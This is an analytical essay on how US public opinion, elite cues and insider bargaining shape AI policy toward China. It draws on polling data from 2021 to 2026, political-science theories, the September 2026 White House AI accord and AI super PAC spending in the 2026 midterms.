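The model has three quantities. P\* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the level it actually has, and R, the "relative preference", is the gap between them. Pollsters usually measure R, because they ask whether the government is doing too much or too little. The model describes changes from one year to the next:

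ΔR = ΔP\* − ΔP

Demand for more of a policy rises when people come to want more of it, and falls when the government supplies more. Suppose the public wants a defense budget of $300 billion and the government spends $250 billion. Many people will say it spends too little. If Congress raises the budget to $290 billion, most of those complaints will stop, though nobody has changed their mind about how much defense the country needs. At $320 billion, people will start to say it spends too much.

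Christopher Wlezien tested this on American defense spending from 1977 to 1991. Surveys had regularly asked whether the country was spending "too much, too little, or about the right amount" on the military. He measured net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little." Each 1% rise in the money Congress appropriated, after inflation, lowered net support by 2.7 points.

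Wlezien had only fifteen yearly observations, so a couple of unusual years could have produced the result. But when he left out 1981 and 1982, the years of Reagan's largest increases, the effect shrank only to about 2.5 points. The response also held among people with different levels of education, which suggests that the news reached well beyond those who follow politics closely. In all five democracies that researchers later compared, opinion responded to changes in defense spending in the same general way.

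People can only react to changes they hear about. They responded much less to spending on social programs, about 0.2 points for each 1% rise in the total, and mostly didn't respond to the budgets of individual programs. Wlezien attributes this to specific news about those budgets being harder to find. Neuner and colleagues quote a critic who noted that research on the thermostat had assumed, without checking what the media reported, that people receive news of policy changes.

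The model changes how to read the AP-NORC finding that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. "Too fast" is a relative preference, so the figure depends on both how fast AI is developing and how fast people want it to develop. Even if the pace people want stayed the same, the figure could rise because AI sped up, or fall because the United States and China agreed to slow down. Opponents of the agreement might then cite the drop as evidence that the public had lost interest in restraint, when people had only got some of the slowdown they wanted.

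AI, however, has no equivalent of an annual defense budget. Companies set much of the pace of AI development, often out of public view. Voters might quickly notice a restriction on consumer products but miss one on training the most powerful models.

Leaders can also influence how much of a policy the public wants. Wlezien found that people wanted more defense spending when they disliked the Soviet Union more. A 10-point rise in net dislike, the share who disliked the country minus the share who liked it, added about 13 points to net support for spending over two years, roughly as much as a 5% budget increase took away. The public's thermostatic response therefore limits a leader only as far as people form their own view of the threat. A president who convinced Americans that China had become more dangerous might weaken their demand for a slowdown without changing how they felt about AI itself.

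### Concern about AI from 2021 to 2026

Repeated polls can show whether opinion on AI is as stable as Page and Shapiro would expect. The longest regular series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans about AI six times since 2021. Pew asks whether, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" one of the three ways listed in the table's headings. The first survey was worded differently, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and giving recognizing speech or pictures as examples of what they do. The table shows the results that Pew Research Center (2026) published with its latest survey.

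| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between the December 2022 and August 2023 surveys. The first took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most people had not yet used it. By the second, concern had risen 14 points, and it has stayed at that level since.

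Whether leaders caused that rise depends on who counts as a leader. Concern reached 52% before President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, and well before Trump revoked it in January 2025. So the public had become worried before the two parties gave voters clear and opposing cues. But prominent scientists and company heads had publicly warned in the spring of 2023 that AI could be catastrophic, and by July Biden had announced voluntary safety commitments from the leading companies. Pew took no reading between December and August, so its series can't separate the effect of those warnings from the effect of ChatGPT. Page and Shapiro's finding about experts suggests that the warnings could have mattered a good deal.

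The next three years better support the view that opinion is steady. AI improved enormously, the presidency changed hands, and the new administration threw out its predecessor's AI policy, but the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52%. If Americans took their feelings about AI mainly from the White House, that share should have moved more.

The steady total hides large shifts within age groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. These shifts nearly offset each other, but they look like two generations changing their minds in opposite directions rather than the random errors in Page and Shapiro's argument.

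Concern also shifted within the parties. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but by June 2025 the two were almost level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, as Pew reported in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Since the national figure hardly changed, Republicans had probably become less worried and Democrats more so. Trump had returned to office that January and was promoting AI. The shift is what one would expect if partisans follow their leaders, and it is the best reason in the Pew data to doubt that concern is fixed. Yet five months into his term, half of Republicans were still more concerned than excited, despite any influence he had. The latest survey predates September 2026, when he dismissed a slowdown, so it can't show how Republicans reacted.

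Pew's question is also a loose measure of support for restraint, because it concerns AI "in daily life", not speed, governments or China. Much of the worry may be about work. In the 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which covers 37 countries, reports that people in many other countries share this fear. Someone who fears for their job might want a treaty with China, but might be just as happy with retraining, higher taxes on AI companies or a domestic ban on replacing workers with AI.

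### Public pressure and the decision to negotiate

Steady public concern can limit leaders only if it reaches the government, and protest is one way it can. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) examined whether protest made the United States more willing to negotiate over nuclear arms. His statistical analysis, also published as *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998), found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) explains that in his case studies, movements mostly influenced whether talks happened and what they were about. Reagan wanted to finish modernizing America's nuclear weapons before entering new talks, but pressure from the movement to freeze the arms race led his administration to negotiate with the Soviet Union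 sooner, though the movement never got the freeze. Eisenhower had preferred other proposals, but protest at home and abroad helped make an end to nuclear testing the priority. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the details, though they could help again when a treaty needed the Senate's approval.

By this standard, public pressure could plausibly get the United States into talks with China sooner, but it is much less likely to decide which AI systems an agreement would cover or how each side would check on the other. The nuclear movements had many people willing to march and organize, which puts much more pressure on a president than a majority telling pollsters it is worried.

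Campaigners for limits on AI put the public at the center of their case. Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him one of its main targets, launched an organization in September 2026 and commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. According to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), the poll's central message was that Democrats and Republicans agree "the American public should decide the future of AI development", not Silicon Valley billionaires. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast.

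The group has an interest in that result, but it also released the less convenient finding that AI came last when the poll asked voters which of 13 issues they cared about. A steady, widely shared preference can still do little to limit a leader if voters give it so little weight. Page and Shapiro, who thought governments should heed the public far more than they do, accepted that officials have considerable freedom to act against its wishes when few people are watching.

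## The view that policy is settled among insiders

On the third view, leaders make AI policy by bargaining with the insiders whose support they need to carry it out. A president may be free to ignore voters who rank AI last among their concerns, but a formal treaty with China would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Intelligence agencies would have to judge whether China was complying, and American companies would have to obey limits on the models they build. On this view, the public has little effect on the bargaining, whether its opinions are steady or borrowed from politicians.

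### The price of insiders' silence

Elizabeth Saunders, who co-wrote the study of when elite cues work, develops this view in a 2024 book about American wars. At the book's launch, transcribed in Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024), she started from the fact that many presidents entered or continued wars they did not expect to win. That is hard to explain if insiders simply turn voters' wishes into policy. Voters don't seem to exert much control afterwards, since they rarely vote on foreign policy and seldom punish defeat or reward victory. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush, for example, both lost elections soon after winning wars.

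Insiders have more ways to hurt a president than voters do. Voters get a chance every two years at most, while insiders meet with the president or write the reports that reach him. They also have their own information and ambitions. But a president can also do more for insiders. He can call in a general or a senator and offer a promotion, a change to the plan or help with a bill, but he has little except speeches to persuade millions of voters.

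This bargaining affects the public because most people leave foreign policy to others until something goes badly wrong. They rely on insiders to pull what Saunders calls the fire alarm. When a general or a leading senator openly attacks a policy, journalists report it, voters start to pay attention, and the president may lose support over a decision he had been free to make. So he has good reason to learn what his critics want and give them enough to keep them quiet.

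In December 2009 Barack Obama announced at West Point that he was sending more troops to Afghanistan. His national security team had disagreed widely about what to do, but all of them supported the decision in the end. Saunders attributes their unity to bargaining behind the scenes rather than a shared preference for war. If she is right, such bargains help produce the united cues that Zaller thought the public follows.

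Her argument is hard to test from the outside, because an official who says nothing may have won a concession, changed their mind or feared for their job. Historians can sometimes work out the reason once the archives open, but nobody can do that for AI yet.

### Why doves pay more than hawks

Hawks tend to favor force and competition, and doves compromise. Saunders thinks bargaining pushes American policy toward war because doves have to concede more to act as they would like.

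Democratic presidents have had a reputation for weakness since 1949, when critics accused Harry Truman of losing China to the Communists, even though he had ordered the atomic bombing of two Japanese cities four years earlier. To guard against the charge, Democrats often bring hawks into their administrations, and then have to listen to them. A Democrat who wants to stay out of a war also needs a known hawk to say that staying out is wise. Saunders's example is John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser. His endorsement would convince people because he so often favors force, but it would be hard to get for the same reason. With a health care bill or another domestic program at risk, the president may decide that a small war is easier. The hawks in the administration then press for more, and the war grows. Saunders calls this the doves' curse, and her cases include Korea and Vietnam.

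Hawks who want a war need support from some doves, who often settle for a procedure, such as a vote in Congress or at the United Nations. Because doves ask for so little in return, hawks can more easily start wars that they should have avoided.

If AI works the same way, a president who wants to race needs the consent of people who worry about safety, and they may settle for audits and committees. A president who wants restraint needs someone known for being tough on China to vouch for it, and that person might ask for a bigger defense budget or looser rules elsewhere. The outcome would lean toward racing even if insiders were evenly split. A hawkish president who wanted an agreement could vouch for it himself, as Nixon could when he went to China.

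The analogy is loose, because Saunders studied decisions about military force, in which many of the insiders worked for the president, as company heads do not. A hawk on China can also fear AI, which would make a convincing endorsement of restraint easier to find. And a dove can always act without one and accept the political damage, as Saunders thinks Obama did in 2013 when he handed the decision on striking Syria to Congress.

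### Business, experts and the public

Saunders describes how insiders win, but her cases can't show how much weight each group carries across foreign policy as a whole. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Jacobs and Page (2005) tried to measure this. They drew on three decades of Chicago Council on Foreign Relations surveys of both ordinary Americans and several kinds of leaders. They estimated how well the views of business leaders, experts, labor leaders and the public each predicted what policy makers said they wanted, both in the same survey and in a later one.

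Internationally oriented business leaders had the strongest and most consistent influence. Experts came second, though Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page suspected that business had influenced the experts too. Labor had a smaller effect, and the public seemed to have considerably less, except under particular conditions. This order was broadly the same for economic, military and diplomatic questions, with some variation between the House, the Senate and the executive branch. Page had argued in earlier work with Robert Shapiro that the public is rational, but a rational public can still have little influence.

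The method has several weaknesses. Jacobs and Page measured the preferences policy makers stated in surveys, which may differ from what they did once an election approached. Officials and business leaders also tend to have similar educations and read the same reports, so they could reach the same view without either influencing the other. Comparing earlier views with later ones helps, but the surveys were about four years apart, which leaves plenty of time for each group to influence the other.

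The results are also hard to interpret when the groups agree. Suppose the public and business leaders agree on eight questions out of ten, and officials side with them on all eight. Those questions can't show whom the officials listened to. If officials side with business on the other two, the public will seem to have no influence, even though it got what it wanted 80% of the time.

The study is therefore decent evidence that officials think more like business leaders than like voters, but weaker evidence that business leaders are the cause. Business leaders are also split on AI, and Jacobs and Page's ranking can't be used to predict which company heads a president would believe.

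### The insiders on AI

Company heads can offer a president economic growth. Their investment in data centers has sped up the American economy and lifted the stock market, so a president would take a threat to cut it seriously. Company heads also know more than the government about what their unreleased systems can do, so officials need their help to write workable limits. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as the advisers behind the president's push for unfettered development.

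Security officials can tell a president that a model is dangerous or that China would cheat on an agreement. Fears of this kind can produce restraint without any public campaign. In June 2026 the White House blocked two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity protections. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), the White House had to use export-control law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law.

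Congressional leaders can bring such a law to a vote or prevent one, and senators can block a treaty. Donors can help legislators who vote as they want and pay for attacks on those who don't. In return, a president can offer government contracts, permission to export chips and support for a federal law that would override the states' AI rules.

### The White House lunch of September 29, 2026

Trump met many of these people at once on September 29, 2026. Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, reports that Huang sat on his right at lunch and Elon Musk on his left. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft also attended, as did OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson.

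Trump and six of the executives signed an accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. According to the accord, it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Until then they are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg said the company heads drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

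This looks much like the bargains Saunders describes. Some of the signatories had just called for a slowdown. Trump gave them procedures, and in return they stood beside him with a signed document. The procedures were a small concession, since some of the companies already followed versions of them and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology. He conceded nothing on mutual restraint. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes him on working with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

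NPR, however, describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or help cut energy costs in places that object to data centers. These promises were concessions to voters rather than to anyone at the meeting. They suggest that voters have more influence over what AI companies build in their towns than over how fast the companies develop more powerful models.

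### What campaign money bought

The AI industry also tried to influence which legislators it would bargain with, mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The industry's super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That was about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending reported in Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), but the groups concentrated much of it on a few races.

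The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its donors' aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Smaller groups joined in, including the conservative Alliance for a Better Future and the Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation.

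The table lists some of the main contests, using figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
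| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
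| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future's clearest success was against Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. But Public First spent nearly twice as much on the other side, so money alone can't explain the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In October Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

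The general election results are weak evidence about the power of money, because Democrats did well across the country and most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. The results also don't refute the view that insiders decide policy, since a donor who wants access to a legislator has little reason to care whether the race was close. Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million in general election spending into safe seats, where money could hardly change the outcome. White has long described crypto and AI groups as backing near-certain winners, partly to buy or reward their loyalty.

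But that defense could explain away almost any result, so it needs its own test. If the money bought influence, legislators whom Leading the Future supported should vote to override state AI laws more often than similar legislators whom it ignored. The donors also seem to have worried about voters. Before the election, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash, which is hard to explain if the public doesn't matter.

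### A fire alarm from the industry

When insiders disagree in public, voters should have a chance to influence policy. By that standard, conditions should have favored restraint in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

The theory does well in one respect, its prediction that presidents will bargain with critics who can raise an alarm. Trump called the warnings a hoax, but within about two weeks of Amodei's call, Amodei had joined him for lunch and signed an accord. Amodei still told reporters that day that AI has "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

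The theory also suggests why the alarm might have achieved less than its sources' prominence would imply. Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger, so voters heard a dispute among experts. The warning should have gained credibility because it went against the speakers' apparent interests, as an endorsement of peace from Bolton would. Sacks challenged that credibility by saying that Amodei's call smacked of an attempt to shut out newer rivals, and that companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. A voter who believed him would have no more reason to trust Amodei than any other businessman asking for favorable rules.

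None of those who called for a slowdown was a Republican senator or a serving intelligence official, the kind of insider a Republican voter would find hardest to dismiss. The president and most of his party's leaders could therefore treat the warning as coming from outside their ranks. If several such insiders had joined the call and public interest had still not grown, that would have been strong evidence against Saunders's account.

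The theory is worse at explaining how the public behaved before September. Half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and opposition to data centers began locally, in both parties. People can see a data center and read their electricity bills without an insider alerting them. Unreleased models and China's promises are harder for them to check, so insiders are likely to have much more control over international restraint than over where companies build.

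### Where the three views part

Suppose leaders keep promoting an AI race while most people are worried about AI. If publics follow their leaders, the worry should fade. If publics limit their leaders, the leaders should retreat or lose votes. If insiders decide policy, both the worry and the race can continue for years. Pew's figures from 2023 to 2026 look most like the last case, because concern hardly moved while the Trump administration loosened AI policy. But someone who thinks voters can constrain leaders could reply that AI did not yet matter enough to voters for them to punish anyone over it.

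The order of events could also help distinguish the views if Huang and the leaders of the intelligence agencies came to favor an agreement with China while the polls stayed flat. If insiders decide policy, it should change soon afterwards. If steady public preferences limit leaders, a change in the insiders' views should matter much less than a rise in the number of people who vote based on AI. If the public follows its leaders, the polls should shift only after the president's announcement.

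The terms of an agreement would also be evidence. If policy is settled among insiders, they should accept limits that barely constrain them, such as November's understanding about humans and military decisions. An agreement that slowed development over the objections of Nvidia and the Pentagon would be strong evidence against the insiders' view. Jeffrey Knopf's work on nuclear arms control suggests that each view may be right about a different stage, since protest helped bring governments into negotiations but then had little influence on the details.

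## Does talk of a race with China weaken support for AI restraint?

Few survey experiments have tested whether Trump's argument about China persuades people who worry about AI. The most relevant one dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

### The arms-race experiment of 2018

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans that year and published the results in 2019. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their GovAI report, describes an experiment in the survey. Zhang and Dafoe told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, propaganda and other uses. A control group read nothing more, while everyone else read one of three short news articles.

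| Article | Argument | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-nationalist | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk |
| One common humanity | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and AI should serve all people instead of destroying civilization | Stephen Hawking |

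People then said whether they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could mean joint research or common safety standards.

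On average, Americans weakly agreed with both statements. Neither the pro-nationalist article nor Hawking's changed either answer much. The article that quoted Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, which seems to be the drop in how strongly people agreed on average, not the share who changed their minds. None of the articles did much to raise support for cooperation with China.

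Musk's article and Hawking's made nearly the same argument, so it is odd that only Musk's appeared to have an effect. Respondents may have found Musk more believable on the subject. The difference could also be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe tested how three articles affected responses to two statements, which gave them six chances to find an effect. If none of the articles had any effect, about one in four such experiments would still produce at least one result that was statistically significant by the usual standard.

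The failure of the pro-nationalist article is only limited evidence that the public will resist talk of a race, because the control group had also just read that an arms race was under way. The experiment therefore measured only the added effect of reading about the rivalry a second time. It was also fairly small, with about 500 people in each group. On a yes-or-no question, groups of that size would miss a five-percentage-point effect about two times in three.

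### Why Zhang and Dafoe wanted to explain the trade-off

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who warns about an arms race has to explain the trade-off between racing and cooperating. Many respondents didn't see one. Of those who wanted cooperation with China, 29% also wanted more military investment. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people's views on one policy barely predicted their views on the other.

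People who read the article with Musk's warning seemed a little more likely to treat the policies as alternatives. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives a correlation of −0.12 for them and −0.06 for the control group, but a gap that small could easily be chance. Zhang and Dafoe suggested op-eds or videos arguing that military investment makes cooperation less likely, but they left testing these to others, so their conclusion about what would work is a sensible guess.

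A hawk would deny that there is a trade-off between building AI and negotiating limits on it. Reagan built up nuclear weapons first and negotiated later, and someone could want to do the same with AI because spending on it might strengthen America's position in talks with China. Voters who want both policies may agree with this view, in which case an article that told them to choose would be taking a side in the argument.

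Alarm about AI doesn't always lead people to favor restraint in its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, on six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that people who find a technology dangerous don't want their own side to be without it. But this is a correlation, and people who see danger everywhere may both fear AI and favor a strong military.

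### Few later experiments

No large experiment seems to have repeated Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 test, even though AI and the way politicians talk about it have changed a lot since then.

*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes the most careful later experiment. Mitts and Raviv preregistered it, recording their plan in advance, and used a representative American sample. They randomly varied both what a message about AI said and who delivered it, so they could separate the effect of an argument from the effect of an elite cue. The messages dealt with racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work and the social effects of language models. None was about China, so the experiment can help show whether AI regulation is becoming a partisan issue, but not whether talk of a race weakens support for it.

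*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is closer to the subject, but its test is much weaker. It describes a survey of 42 people, recruited from a LessWrong Telegram channel, who estimated how likely the United States and China were to take four cooperative steps. About half of them first imagined being president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. As the title suggests, this may have raised their estimates. But with about 21 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect only an effect nearly as large as the typical difference between one person and the next. Higher estimates also wouldn't show that people wanted cooperation more.

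Surveys that could have tested whether talk of a race with China weakens support for AI restraint have not included such a test. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) draws on a large American survey that asked about government regulation that slows down AI development. The researchers tried some variations in wording, but did not compare frames systematically because that would have made the survey too long. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries on which features people want in AI regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to favor regulation, but their political ideology made no difference. If that holds for Americans, left and right had not yet taken opposite sides on whether AI needs rules, and a strong partisan cue could still divide them.

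### What pollsters ask about China

With so few experiments, most of the evidence comes from polls that mention China in the question. The most useful is an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. It was online by July 2024, before Trump returned to office. Americans first chose between policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and policies that allow it, and 66% chose limits while 19% chose rapid development. When they chose again after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for rapid development rose to 33%.

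Such a large shift after a single reminder suggests that about a quarter of the people who favored limits did so only while they weren't thinking about China. But everyone heard the reminder, so there was no control group. Some people may have switched because being asked the same question twice made them think the pollster wanted a new answer, while others may have kept their first answer to look consistent. The reminder was also one-sided, since nobody mentioned the dangers of AI before people chose again, yet limits still led speed by 17 points.

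Other pollsters have asked about safety and competition, either in one question or separately. Several of the polls' sponsors wanted a particular answer. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members' jobs AI threatens. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, ran a 2024 poll that TIME covered. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes surveys by Change Research, the polling firm where Swartz works.

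News organizations and research institutes have asked similar questions. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes one by Politico. Pew Research Center, in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and RAND, in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), asked only about leadership in AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September survey of likely voters, covered safety without mentioning China.

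The table groups these polls by the choice they offered respondents. The questions appear as the sources describe them, which is not always the full wording.

| Choice | Sponsor and source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership alone | Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
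| Leadership alone | RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 to 10? | 37% gave 10, 72% gave 6 or more |
| Safety alone | Not named, in *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters, September 2026 | Safety or innovation in AI? | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Separate ratings | Human Artistry Campaign, in Jones | Americans, published March 2026 | Support for AI guardrails, and the importance of leading China in technology | Guardrails more popular |
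| Lead or safety | Fox News, in Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Lead or safety | AI Policy Institute, in TIME | Voters, June 2024 | Use America's advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, or build it as fast as possible to outpace China? | 50% stop, 23% build |
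| Slow down alone | America's New Majority Project | Americans, by July 2024 | Limit rapid AI development in the US, or enable it? (after a reminder about China) | 50% limit, 33% enable |
| Slow down alone | Change Research, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority for stricter rules |
| Slow down alone | Politico, in Goddard | Over 2,000 adults, September 2026 | Is it acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Split |

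### Why the answers differ

Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, and around four in ten feel strongly about it. RAND found that 72% thought leadership important, and concluded that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a race the country must win. But the 72% includes everyone who scored leadership even slightly above the middle of the scale. Pew's figure was 43%, or 77% if "somewhat important" answers are included. A share similar to Pew's 43% called competing with China highly important in the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders covered.

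RAND's poll also gives a reason to doubt that fear of China drives this wish. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND suggests that many of them see AI mainly as an opportunity. If so, warnings about China might do little to strengthen their wish for America to lead, and evidence that AI can be developed profitably under strict rules might do more to persuade them to support restraint.

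Support for restraint seems to depend on how clearly a poll question says that restraint could mean falling behind China. Fox asked voters to choose between careful and fast development without saying that being careful would let China win, so a voter could choose caution and still expect the United States to stay ahead. When Politico told people that slowing down might mean falling behind, they split. The polls also differ in their dates, samples and other wording, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from mentioning that risk. But the before-and-after figures from America's New Majority Project also suggest that mentioning it matters.

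Change Research also mentioned the possible loss of America's lead, and still found a majority for restraint. But it asked about stricter rules, while Politico asked about slowing down, and many people may believe that companies can obey strict rules without losing much speed. An earlier Change Research survey, of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, found majorities both for stricter rules, even if they made American companies less competitive, and for keeping America's lead over China. Swartz takes this to mean that voters care about both, but more about safety. Republicans were less sure than Democrats, but in 2026 more of them supported AI regulation than opposed it, even when the question included the possible loss of the lead.

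Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 48% of Americans in Politico's poll agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause in development, including 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Kamala Harris's voters. In the same poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, so at least 15% saw that possibility without agreeing to a pause. The pause question, as Landymore reports it, did not mention falling behind China, though some of these respondents may have thought of China anyway. Others may doubt that a pause would help, or think the benefits are worth the risk.

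### When the alternative changes

Support for a policy also depends on what alternative pollsters offer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. One option was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards.

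This 42-point difference is much larger than the 16-point fall that followed the reminder about China. Support for a ban on local data centers also depended on the alternative, though less. It was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was data centers with guardrails. Voters seem to have been rejecting the alternative as much as endorsing the ban. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That sounds much like the ban, but respondents could agree with it without having to reject another option.

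A campaigner could quote the 82%, the 63% or the 21% as the share of voters who want to halt more powerful AI. The 21% is probably the best guide when moderate regulation is a serious option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) supports this, reporting a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. If politicians offered only a race or a ban, the 63% would matter more.

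The AI Policy Institute also reports that support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight framings. This is weak evidence that support is hard to shift, because the items described different policies, from national security tests to a formal review like the one for new drugs, rather than one policy framed in different ways. The institute also campaigns for caution, so an opponent would want to see the same policies tested with wording from the other side.

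### The missing question about slowing down together

None of these polls included mutual restraint as an option. People who oppose the United States slowing down alone might accept a deal that slows China too, since it would remove the risk they fear. Polls that cover only an American slowdown could therefore make the public look more opposed to restraint than it is.

In response to the AI Policy Institute's 2024 question, half of voters wanted to stop any country from building a very powerful AI system. But the question described the United States using its advantage to enforce safety rules on the world, and China would have no obvious reason to agree to that. In the institute's 2026 survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it, but cooperation with allies is fairly easy to support, and China is not an American ally. Zhang and Dafoe's statement about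 cooperating with China is still the closest to a question about a joint slowdown, though it covered safety standards and joint research, not a slower pace.

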